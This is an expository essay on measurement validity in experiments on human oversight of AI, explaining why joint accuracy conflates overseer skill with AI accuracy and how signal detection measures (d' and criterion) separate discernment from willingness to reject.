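# Measurement validity in experiments on human oversight of AI

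## What oversight experiments measure and what makes a measure valid

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening to reduce risk. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a brain scan is doing this, and so is a programmer who reviews code from an AI agent. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues add that oversight fails easily. Overseers miss wrong outputs and sometimes introduce errors of their own.

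Researchers who study human oversight of AI test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, and whether training, explanations of the AI's output or debates between AI systems make them better at it. They usually measure joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with an AI's help.

Measurement validity is whether a score supports the conclusion researchers draw from it. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with tests and scores, has worked on this problem for about a century, mostly for school examinations, aptitude tests and personality questionnaires. The problem is acute in oversight experiments because joint accuracy measures how well a person and an AI perform together, but researchers often use it to draw conclusions about the person.

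### How an oversight experiment works

A researcher collects questions whose correct answers she already knows. An AI system answers each of them and gets some wrong. Some studies use a real model, while others simulate one, which lets the researcher fix the number of errors in advance. A participant, the overseer, reads each question and the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. An overseer who rejects the answer usually has to supply another. The researcher then computes the joint accuracy, which is the share of final answers that are correct. To test a training course, she gives it to one group of participants but not to another and compares the two groups' joint accuracy. If she finds no statistically significant difference, she has a null result.

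On a question with a single right answer, an item can end in four ways:

| | Overseer accepts the AI's answer | Overseer rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct decision | False alarm: the final decision is wrong |
| AI is wrong | Miss: the final decision is wrong | Hit: the final decision is correct only if the overseer's own answer is |

The hit rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the overseer rejects. Joint accuracy combines all four outcomes (wrong or correct outputs, each rejected or accepted) into one number.

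Experiments differ in when participants see the AI's answer. In a concurrent design, they see it with the question and respond once. In a sequential design, they first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and keep or change their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used a sequential protocol and 4 used a concurrent one; some used both. The review selected studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the split may differ in the wider literature.

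The sequential design yields more information than the concurrent design. When a participant's final answer matches the AI's, she may have chosen that answer before seeing the advice, or she may have switched to it afterward. A researcher with a concurrent design cannot tell which happened. But asking for a first answer makes participants commit themselves before they see the advice, which real overseers seldom do (a lawyer who checks an AI's draft contract does not first write one herself). It also makes them think the question through, which may leave them better prepared to notice a mistake than they would be at work.

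Even without a participant's first answer, researchers can learn a good deal by scoring the items the AI got right separately from those it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for a subset of 122 low-confidence items, where human judgement should matter most. When the AI was right, a form of assistance called Top-2 raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the baseline (p = 0.006). When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.213). Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones would adopt both equally often, so participants had some ability to tell them apart, but not much. A single average over all the items would have shown that people did better with help,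 but not that most of the benefit came on items where the AI needed no correction.

### Overseer skill and its neighbours

In psychology, a construct is an attribute that a test should capture but that nobody can observe directly. The construct here is overseer skill, the ability to tell sound AI output from flawed output and, when the task requires it, to correct the flaw.

Oversight ability has three parts: spotting errors, leaving correct output alone, and repairing errors. Leaving correct output alone matters because a person who rejects everything catches every error but is useless as an overseer. Repair can be the scarcest of the three. In the Top-2 experiment, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Those who adopted one were right 22.0% of the time, so "adopting" a wrong suggestion did not always produce a wrong answer, and the 39%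 who did not adopt give only a rough hit rate for spotting errors. Repair matters more on open questions, where the overseer must still find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, than on yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the wrong answer gives the right one.

Whether an overseer catches an error also depends on more than skill. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions: how detectable the error is, how capable the overseer is of identifying it, and how well the available interventions work. Only the second is an attribute of the person, so a skilled reviewer will look like a poor one if the bug is subtle or she has no way to intervene.

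Several other attributes lie close to overseer skill, and a careless measure will pick them up instead.

Solo skill is how well a person does the task without an AI. It helps with oversight because someone who can solve a problem can compare her solution with the AI's. But someone who could never have devised a proof may still notice that its fourth line divides by zero, while an expert who skims it may miss the error. There is some evidence that solo skill and skill at overseeing an AI are different. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Riedl and Weidmann found people's ability with an AI to be a distinct trait from their ability alone. They separated the two using item response theory, a family of statistical models that link a person's ability to the chance of success on each question. The finding supports a separate overseer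 skill only indirectly, because ability with an AI includes more than catching its errors.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. They also describe the opposite and more troublesome case, in which people perform well merely by complying with everything a highly accurate system recommends.

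Willingness to defer is a person's general readiness to accept the AI's answer, whatever its quality. Two overseers may be equally good at telling good output from bad, but if one rejects output at the slightest suspicion and the other only when certain, their hit rates and false-alarm rates will differ. Signal detection theory provides the standard method for separating discernment from willingness to defer.

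The number of checks people run and how confident they feel are also poor measures of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent working on code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied widely. By either measure, oversight would have appeared to be going well.

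### Construct validity

In the first half of the twentieth century, researchers mostly validated a test by correlating it with a separate criterion, such as college grades or a supervisor's ratings. This works if the criterion is beyond dispute. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where it isn't, such as tests of anxiety, which can't be equated with any single observable quantity.

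Oversight experiments face this difficulty even when they have an answer key for every item. The key shows whether a decision was right, but not whether the overseer saw the error, guessed, or went along with an AI that happened to be correct. Researchers who publish a finding about training or debate also usually mean it to hold beyond the questions and AI they tested. Their finding is about a construct, meaning something about people that should carry over to other tasks and systems.

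Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that relate it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Validating a measure means deriving predictions from this network and checking them. In a rough network for overseer skill, people who know a subject should outscore people who do not, overseers should catch a smaller share of subtle errors than of blatant ones, and practice with feedback should raise scores. Replacing the AI with a more accurate one should not raise scores, because it does not make anyone a better overseer.

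Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment tested the prediction poorly. If a training course leaves joint accuracy unchanged, the course may have taught nothing, it may have taught a good deal that joint accuracy did not register, or the study may have had too few participants to show a difference of plausible size. The null result alone does not favour any of these explanations. A later article, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, proposes treating the evaluation of theories and the validation of tests as separate tasks, but interpreting a null result requires both.

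Two examples in the 1955 paper apply almost unchanged to oversight research, and one of them is about coaching. A test that responds to coaching is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching improves the pupil's intellectual functioning in school, but a poor one if the coaching improves only test-taking. The oversight counterpart is a course that teaches people to accept the AI's answer more often. If the AI is accurate, the joint accuracy of person and AI may well rise even though the person has learned nothing about recognising errors.

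In the other example, researchers scored tests of "empathy" by how well a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that these scores depended on how the judge habitually perceived people in general, so they could not serve as evidence that the judge read the particular person's cues. The analysis needed only the scoring formula, with no new experiment. Joint accuracy can be analyzed in the same way.

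Samuel Messick later drew the various kinds of validity evidence together under construct validity. In his view, as Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), puts it, validity is not a property of the test but of the meaning of its scores. Construct validity in this sense is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. It follows that one and the same score can be valid under one reading and invalid under another. Messick names two major threats:

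- Construct under-representation: the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct.
- Construct-irrelevant variance: scores vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct. This can make a test irrelevantly difficult for some people, as when a history examination demands advanced reading. It can also make a test irrelevantly easy, as when a clue in the wording gives the answer away.

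Michael Kane's argument-based approach is more practical than these definitions because it gives researchers a place to start. The researcher writes out the steps from what a person did to what the researcher wants to claim, then finds evidence for each. Peh and colleagues summarise these steps as four inferences: scoring (from performance to score), generalisation (from these tasks to similar ones), extrapolation (to performance in the real domain) and a decision.

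Suppose a hospital is considering a course on checking AI diagnoses, and the evidence is an experiment with a hundred scans. The scoring inference holds if the score captures the key aspects of what participants did, including whether they noticed the errors. Generalisation holds if another hundred scans would have given much the same result. This is not guaranteed, since Peh and colleagues note that a person's score in a performance assessment depends heavily on which tasks they get. Extrapolation holds if good scores in the laboratory go with good oversight on the ward. This depends partly on who the participants are, and in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed they were novices. The decision to buy the course depends on all three inferences and on costs. Joint accuracy already has a problem at the scoring inference, which more scans or real radiologists would not fix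 by themselves.

### A simpler view of validity

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects the view that validity is a matter of interpretation and argument. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement's outcomes. On this view, networks of correlations and expert judgements may help show whether these two conditions hold, but they do not make a test valid. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, even if nobody has ever collected evidence of this.

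The existence condition is a challenge for oversight research because there may be no general overseer skill to measure. If people who catch errors in computer code are no better than others at catching errors in legal advice, "overseer skill" may be a name for a set of domain-specific abilities, in which case no general test of it could be valid. Riedl and Weidmann found a distinct trait, which gives some support to the idea of a general skill, but the question remains open.

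The causal condition is in one way too easy to meet. A person who gets better at finding and repairing errors, and changes in no other respect, will make more correct decisions. Joint accuracy therefore responds to overseer skill and meets the condition, read literally, even where the response is too small for any affordable experiment to detect. Messick's question of degree is more useful for judging a metric in practice. Borsboom and colleagues contribute advice on method, which is that validation research should study the processes through which the attribute affects the test score. In an oversight experiment, part of that process is psychological, because a person's discernment has to turn into a decision to accept or reject. The effect of those decisions on joint accuracy is arithmetic and can be worked out on paper.

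### The two threats in one score

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with one right answer, and gets 80 right. Ann accepts every answer, so her joint accuracy with the AI is 80%. Ben reads carefully. He rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and replaces them with the right ones, but he also rejects 10 of the 80 correct answers. He ends up with 70 correct answers that he left alone and 10 that he repaired, so his joint accuracy is also 80%.

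Ann's hit rate is zero, while Ben's is 50% with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Ben can tell good output from bad to a considerable extent and Ann has shown no sign that she can, yet they have the same joint accuracy. Messick discusses this kind of under-representation in algebra placement tests, where a total score lets good performance on some skills make up for poor performance on others. He wanted the structure of a score to match the structure of the construct. Joint accuracy doesn't meet this standard because it adds together the separate parts of overseer skill, so they can't be examined individually.

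The other threat appears if the researcher replaces the AI with one that answers 90 questions correctly. Ann now scores 90%, still without reading a word. Peh and colleagues call copying an AI's answer a new and unusually powerful source of construct-irrelevant easiness, at least on a test meant to measure the person's own contribution. A test can also add irrelevant difficulty. If the AI writes at length and time is limited, slow readers will miss errors they would otherwise have recognised. Whether that is a flaw depends on the job, since some overseers do work under time pressure. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue".

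Joint accuracy is a valid measure of how well people and an AI perform together. A hospital that wants to know whether its current doctors and AI reach more correct diagnoses together should measure it, and the AI's accuracy belongs in that result. But joint accuracy doesn't measure the people alone, so if it stays the same after a course or an explanation, that doesn't show that they learned nothing.

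Suppose Ann takes a course and comes out performing as Ben does. She has gained a real skill, but the experiment returns a null result. The whole literature faces the question of when a real change in overseer skill leaves the outcome metric unchanged. In Ann's case, the errors she caught were exactly offset by the good answers she spoiled. With a more accurate AI, there would have been fewer errors to catch, so even a large gain in skill would have affected only a few decisions. The comparison between groups can also mislead if equally skilled people tend to score differently in the two conditions, which psychometricians call a failure of measurement invariance.

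## How joint accuracy depends on the AI's error rate

On a yes-or-no task, three quantities fix joint accuracy: the AI's own accuracy, the overseer's hit rate and the overseer's false-alarm rate. Write p for the share of questions the AI answers correctly, H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate. The final decision is correct if the AI was right and the overseer let its answer stand, which happens on a share p(1 − FA) of the questions. It is also correct if the AI was wrong and the overseer rejected its answer, which happens on a share (1 − p)H. Joint accuracy, J, is the sum:

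J = p(1 − FA) + (1 − p)H

Medical statisticians have long used the same expression. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) applies it to tests for disease. Sick patients correspond to the AI's wrong outputs, the test's sensitivity to H, and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) to 1 − FA. One example is an exercise test that flags about 60% of patients with coronary disease and clears about 91% of those without it. With the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, its overall accuracy is 89.4% in a population where 5% have the disease, 75.5% where half do, and 63.1% where 90% do.

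Grunau and Linn add that the researcher sets the prevalence in such a study by choosing how many sick and healthy people to recruit, often based on budget or convenience. An oversight researcher likewise sets p when she picks the questions or simulates the AI, so the joint accuracy she reports depends partly on her own design decisions.

### What a caught error is worth

According to the formula, each additional percentage point of hit rate adds only 1 − p points to joint accuracy, while each additional point of false alarms subtracts p points. Even an excellent course, one that raises the hit rate from 40% to 60% without causing extra false alarms, would add 6 points to joint accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time, 2 points if it is right 90% of the time and 0.4 points if it is right 98% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, one extra point of false alarms cancels the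 gain from nine extra points of hit rate.

Consider two overseers who each review 1,000 answers from an AI with 90% accuracy:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.072 |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Correct answers spoiled, out of 900 | 45 | 65 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.895 | 0.895 |

B catches 50% more errors than A and is also more discerning, as measured by d' from signal detection theory. Like Ann's course, a course that turned people like A into people like B would produce a null result in joint accuracy, however many participants took it.

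A and B have equal joint accuracy only when the AI is right about 90% of the time. When the AI is right 70% of the time, B's joint accuracy is higher, at 0.830 compared with 0.785 for A. When it is right 98% of the time, A's is higher, at 0.939 compared with 0.921 for B. Three laboratories could therefore test the same two people with AIs that are 70%, 90% and 98% accurate and report, respectively, that B is better, that there is no difference, and that A is better.

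Joint accuracy can also rise while people get worse at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately, and some saw written explanations. With the fullest display, people followed 77.4% of correct advice, up from 67.8% with the barest, but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%. The formula turns these rates into joint accuracies of about 0.67 for the fullest display and 0.62 for the barest, so on joint accuracy alone the fuller display would have looked like an improvement in oversight. Mishra and colleagues warn that team accuracy cannot distinguish people who are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice from people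 who merely follow correct advice more often.

### Repair and first answers

On a question with more than two possible answers, the formula also needs r, the probability that an overseer who rejects a wrong answer supplies the right one:

J = p(1 − FA) + (1 − p)Hr

A yes-or-no task has r = 1. If A and B repaired errors only 28.9% of the time, as participants did in the Top-2 experiment, B's 20 extra hits per 100 errors would raise joint accuracy by about 0.6 points instead of 2, while the extra false alarms would lower it by as much as before. B would then score 0.853 and A 0.867, so the person who finds more errors would look like the weaker overseer. The benefit of teaching people to repair errors is limited in the same way, because a gain in r raises joint accuracy only in proportion to (1 − p)H.

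A sequential design changes the formula but keeps the weighting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no tasks. Let q be the person's accuracy alone, k the rate at which someone with a right answer keeps it against wrong advice, and t the rate at which someone with a wrong answer takes correct advice. (The paper calls the rate of following correct advice the "hit rate", which is close to the reverse of the usage here.) If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, then:

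J = qp + q(1 − p)k + (1 − q)pt

For a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, resisting bad advice (k) has a weight of 0.07 in joint accuracy, and taking good advice (t) has a weight of 0.27. Taking good advice therefore counts almost four times as much, although only resisting bad advice is oversight in the sense that matters for safety. Joint accuracy also depends on q, the person's accuracy without the AI, so it will rise if people get better at the task itself, even if they handle the AI's answers no better.

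### Beating the AI

Many experiments compare the person and the AI together with the AI working alone. The overseer improves on the AI when J is greater than p, which reduces to (1 − p)H > p × FA. In words, she must put right more answers than she spoils. Rearranged, the condition is:

H / FA > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which the overseer cannot affect. At 75% accuracy the hit rate must be more than 3 times the false-alarm rate, at 90% more than 9 times and at 99% more than 99 times. Overseer A has a ratio of 8 and overseer B a ratio of 8.3. Both beat an AI with 75% accuracy, with joint accuracies of 0.81 and 0.85, and both narrowly lose to one with 90%. If a vendor upgraded the AI from 75% to 90%, the same overseers would go from useful to apparently harmful. An overseer who catches every error but rejects 5% of correct answers still cannot beat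 an AI that is right more than about 95% of the time.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They randomly assigned 373 people to judge whether written statements were true with the help of predictions from a fictitious AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of lies from truths. People with the weak AI scored 0.57, not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54. People with the strong AI scored 0.76, far below the AI's 0.90, and Loconte and colleagues concluded that human involvement made detection worse. Because assignment was random, the second group was probably not worse at spotting lies. It was compared with a much higher AI score, although participants also knew how accurate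 their AI was and followed the more accurate one more.

When the AI makes very few errors, comparing joint accuracy with the AI's own accuracy is no longer worthwhile. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* left one set of factual questions out of its tests of combined judgement because the AI already answered 98.3% of them correctly, so even a flawless overseer could have added only 1.7 points. On the remaining questions, the best rule for choosing between the human answer and the AI's reached 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, which limited how much even a perfect rule could improve on the AI.

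Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, arrive at the same condition from the sequential design. They call it Human Correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for complementarity if the AI is the more accurate of the two and people never abandon an answer on which they and the AI agree. They then examine seven clinical studies, treating each decision as right or wrong. Their published counts yield the following rates:

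| Study | AI accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | H/FA | Ratio needed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| Electrocardiograms | 70% | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 83% | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 81% | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
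| Endoscopy, colitis | 80% | 63% | 10.4% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |

The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in three studies: spinal X-rays, colitis and colorectal endoscopy. The radiologists who read knee scans were less accurate than the AI even though they caught 66% of its errors, compared with 42% for the colorectal endoscopists. The small-bowel and colitis studies had nearly the same AI accuracy and false-alarm rate, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the hit rate. A difference of about 23 points in hit rate produced a difference of 4 points in joint accuracy.

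In all four studies where the clinicians lost, the AI had been more accurate than they were alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. That may happen, but arithmetic alone explains some of the pattern. If the clinicians had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates while overseeing the 73%-accurate colorectal AI, all but the electrocardiogram group would have beaten it. They might not have kept those rates, since a different AI makes different mistakes and people may treat it differently.

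### The range of scores at each level of adherence

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines adherence as the share of the AI's answers that the overseer accepts, right or wrong. For each level of adherence, it calculates the highest and lowest joint accuracy she could reach on a yes-or-no task.

In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and the overseer accepts seven. If she accepts the seven right ones, joint accuracy is 100%. If all three of her rejections fall on right answers, she has accepted all three wrong ones and joint accuracy is 40%. Scores of 60% and 80% are also possible. Over many decisions, if a is the share of recommendations the overseer accepts (her adherence) and p is the AI's accuracy, their results reduce to a best score of 1 − |a − p| and a worst score of |a − (1 − p)|.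 The best score is below 100% whenever adherence differs from the AI's accuracy. For example, an overseer who accepts more answers than the AI got right must have accepted some wrong ones.

If p is the AI's accuracy, the gap between the best and worst scores is at most 2(1 − p), or 60 percentage points when the AI is 70% accurate and 20 when it is 90% accurate. The scores for good and bad oversight therefore get closer as the AI improves. To beat the AI, an overseer must accept more than 2p − 1 of its answers, which means more than 40% at 70% accuracy and more than 80% at 90%.

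The framework can also be used to work backwards from joint accuracy to adherence. If an AI is right 70% of the time and joint accuracy is 70%, adherence can be anything from 40% to 100%. At 100%, the overseer accepts every answer and catches no errors. At 40%, she rejects all 30 wrong answers in every hundred, but also 30 of the 70 correct ones. Her hit rate can therefore be anything from zero to 100% with the same joint accuracy.

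Researchers can misread the effect of an intervention in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people working with an AI that is right 70% of the time. These people cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, accept half of them and so score 50%. One kind of explanation lowers the share they accept to 30%, another raises it to 90%, and each raises joint accuracy to 60%. People who see the first explanation now catch every error, while those who see the second catch none and gain their 10 points by accepting more answers. Joint accuracy can also exceed the AI's by luck. Someone who accepts 95 of 100 answers from an AI with 60% accuracy, without being able to tell which are right, has about a 31% chance of scoring higher than the AI alone.

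Adherence is cheap to report, and on yes-or-no tasks it is enough to recover the two rates that joint accuracy conceals:

H = (J + 1 − a − p) / 2(1 − p)

FA = (1 − a + p − J) / 2p

Schoeffer and colleagues did an equivalent calculation for a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan. The AI was right about 67.4% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations accepted 85.9% of its recommendations and were right 61.5% of the time. These figures imply a hit rate of about 13% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%, so participants rejected correct recommendations slightly more often than wrong ones, and nearly all of their accuracy came from the AI.

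### When joint accuracy is the right measure

Joint accuracy is still a reasonable measure of decisions. A patient wants the right diagnosis and has no reason to care whether the doctor or the software supplied it. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests, defends prevalence-weighted accuracy on these grounds, arguing that correct classification matters most and that sensitivity and specificity are only means to it. It points out that a test can have exceptional sensitivity and still be wrong half the time if the disease is rare. Similarly, an overseer who catches every error of a 90%-accurate AI but also rejects half of its correct answers has a joint accuracy of 55%, and no sensible hospital would have her oversee the system.

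The defence holds only under two conditions. The AI must make errors about as often in the experiment as it will in use, or the score won't reflect the decisions people will actually make. A missed error must also be about as harmful as a false alarm, because joint accuracy counts them equally. If a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan, B is the better overseer at 90%, even though the scores are tied.

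A hospital that meets both conditions can reasonably choose either A or B as long as its AI is right 90% of the time. But if it concluded from their equal joint accuracy that A and B were equally skilled, and assigned A to a type of scan on which the AI is right only 70% of the time, it would get about 45 more wrong diagnoses per thousand than with B.

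## Separating the ability to spot errors from the readiness to reject

The ranking of overseers A and B by joint accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a hospital that wants to know who is better at recognising a bad diagnosis needs another measure. Hit rates alone aren't enough, because an overseer can raise hers by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and sensory psychology in the early 1950s, uses a person's hit rate and false-alarm rate to calculate two numbers. One measures how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and the other measures how much evidence she needs before she rejects an output.

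### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer who checks an answer forms an impression of how suspicious it looks. Signal detection theory treats this impression as a matter of degree, with some random noise. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Plotted on a scale of suspicion, correct and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer picks a cut-off on the scale and rejects every answer beyond it.

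Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off. A positive c means that the overseer needs strong evidence before she rejects, and a negative c means that slight evidence is enough. If both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the two measures follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

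d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Overseer A, with a hit rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, has a d' of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. Overseer B, with rates of 0.60 and 0.072, has a d' of 1.71 and a c of 0.60. B's higher d' means that B is better than A at telling errors from correct outputs, and B's lower c means that B is also more ready to reject. Neither formula includes the AI's accuracy, so laboratories with AIs that are 70%, 90% and 98% accurate would all find B better at telling the two apart, provided the three AIs' errors were equally hard to spot.

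In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) gives an example from memory research of how percentages mislead. One participant recognises 84% of the faces she has seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% but also claims to recognise half of the new faces. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of 2.0. Wixted adds that a test must include both kinds of item, since someone who says "yes" to every face gets a perfect score on a test made up of old faces. Similarly, someone who rejects every statement gets a perfect score on an oversight test that consists only of errors. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that candidates who are suspicious of everything lose marks.

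The formulas fail when an observed rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This is common in oversight experiments, where a participant may see only five errors and catch them all. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors shown, and treats false alarms the same way. Five hits out of five become 5.5/6, or 0.92. Wixted's correction changes only the extreme values, replacing 1 with 1 − 0.5/N and 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of items. Five hits out of five then become 0.90. With so few errors, the choice of correction changes d' by about 0.1. Wixted advises treating a large number of extreme rates as a fault in the experiment, which may be too easy or too short.

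In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, a fuller display made people follow correct advice more often but override wrong advice less often. From the barest display to the fullest, d' rose from about 0.31 to 0.38, while c rose from 0.31 to 0.56. People became only slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but they wanted more evidence before going against the AI.

### When it is rational to reject rarely

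An overseer who accepts nearly everything may look careless. Whether she is depends on how often the AI errs and what each kind of mistake costs. With p again as the AI's accuracy, let G be the gain from rejecting a wrong answer instead of accepting it, and L the loss from rejecting a correct one. Suppose an answer gives her an impression x. She should reject it if

(1 − p) × f_wrong(x) × G > p × f_correct(x) × L

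where f_wrong(x) and f_correct(x) are the heights of the two bell curves at x. Dividing through gives the likelihood ratio at which rejection starts to pay:

β* = [p / (1 − p)] × [L / G]

Peh and colleagues give this rule for checking an AI's work, and Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give its equivalent for detecting rare events such as malfunctions. With two normal curves of equal width, the best criterion is c* = ln β* / d'. For overseer B, whose d' is 1.71, it works out as follows:

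| AI accuracy | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.49 | 64% | 8.8% | 83.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.28 | 34% | 1.6% | 91.9% |
| 98% | 1 | 2.27 | 8% | 0.1% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 80% | 19.6% | 80.4% |

B's criterion of 0.60 is about right for an AI with 70% accuracy, but with a 90%-accurate AI it leads her to reject too many answers, assuming that wrongly rejecting an answer is as bad as wrongly accepting one. Raising it to 1.28 would increase joint accuracy from 89.5% to 91.9%, although she would catch only 34% of the errors instead of 60% and would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a 98%-accurate AI, she would miss 92% of the errors at the criterion that maximises joint accuracy. A low hit rate is therefore poor evidence of low skill if the participants knew that the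 AI was usually right.

In the last row, a missed error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so B should reject far more often, even though joint accuracy is then 80.4%, well below the AI's own 90%. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance in these terms, as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. If the overseer seldom knows the right answer, rejecting a wrong one gains little, so G is small and she has less reason to reject.

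People often err in the opposite direction and reject too much. *Beyond AI advice* applied signal detection theory to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, the AI was right about 62% of the time. But they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6. People who can barely tell good advice from bad should accept most of the advice of an AI with that record. They were right in roughly 52% of the disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always deferred. In a laboratory study by Douer and Meyer, participants who were poor at a classification task also relied too little on a system that was much better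 at it.

### Why researchers apply the theory to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors. They therefore call for research on what affects people's sensitivity to errors and what affects their response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Each can depend on the task, the system and the person. Separating the two is useful because the remedies differ. An overseer with low sensitivity (a low d') may need training or better information, whereas one with a badly placed criterion for reporting errors may only need to learn how often the AI errs and how serious a missed error is.

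Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. They say it requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure at any of these points would lower d'. If the interface hides the log entry that reveals a fault, even an expert will have a d' near zero, so d' depends on the information available as well as on the person.

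Langer and colleagues extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires the researcher to first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose an AI shortlists job applicants. Its lists could be considered fair if every applicant faces the same cut-off score, or only if equal shares of men and women pass. An overseer who holds the second view will reject some lists that a researcher with the first view counts as fair. The researcher will score those rejections as false alarms, so the overseer's d' will be low because she disagrees with the researcher's standard, even if she is excellent at spotting what she considers unfair.

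### Experiments that track the criterion

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design of an interface can move the criterion without changing accuracy. They showed 290 participants in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present among them. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's advice came from pre-generated outputs of GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and was right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller randomly assigned each participant to one of five interfaces. One had no AI, three showed a recommendation, and the fifth let people explore the evidence without one. The coefficients for the criterion, compared with the group that had no AI, were:

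| Interface | Difference in c | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
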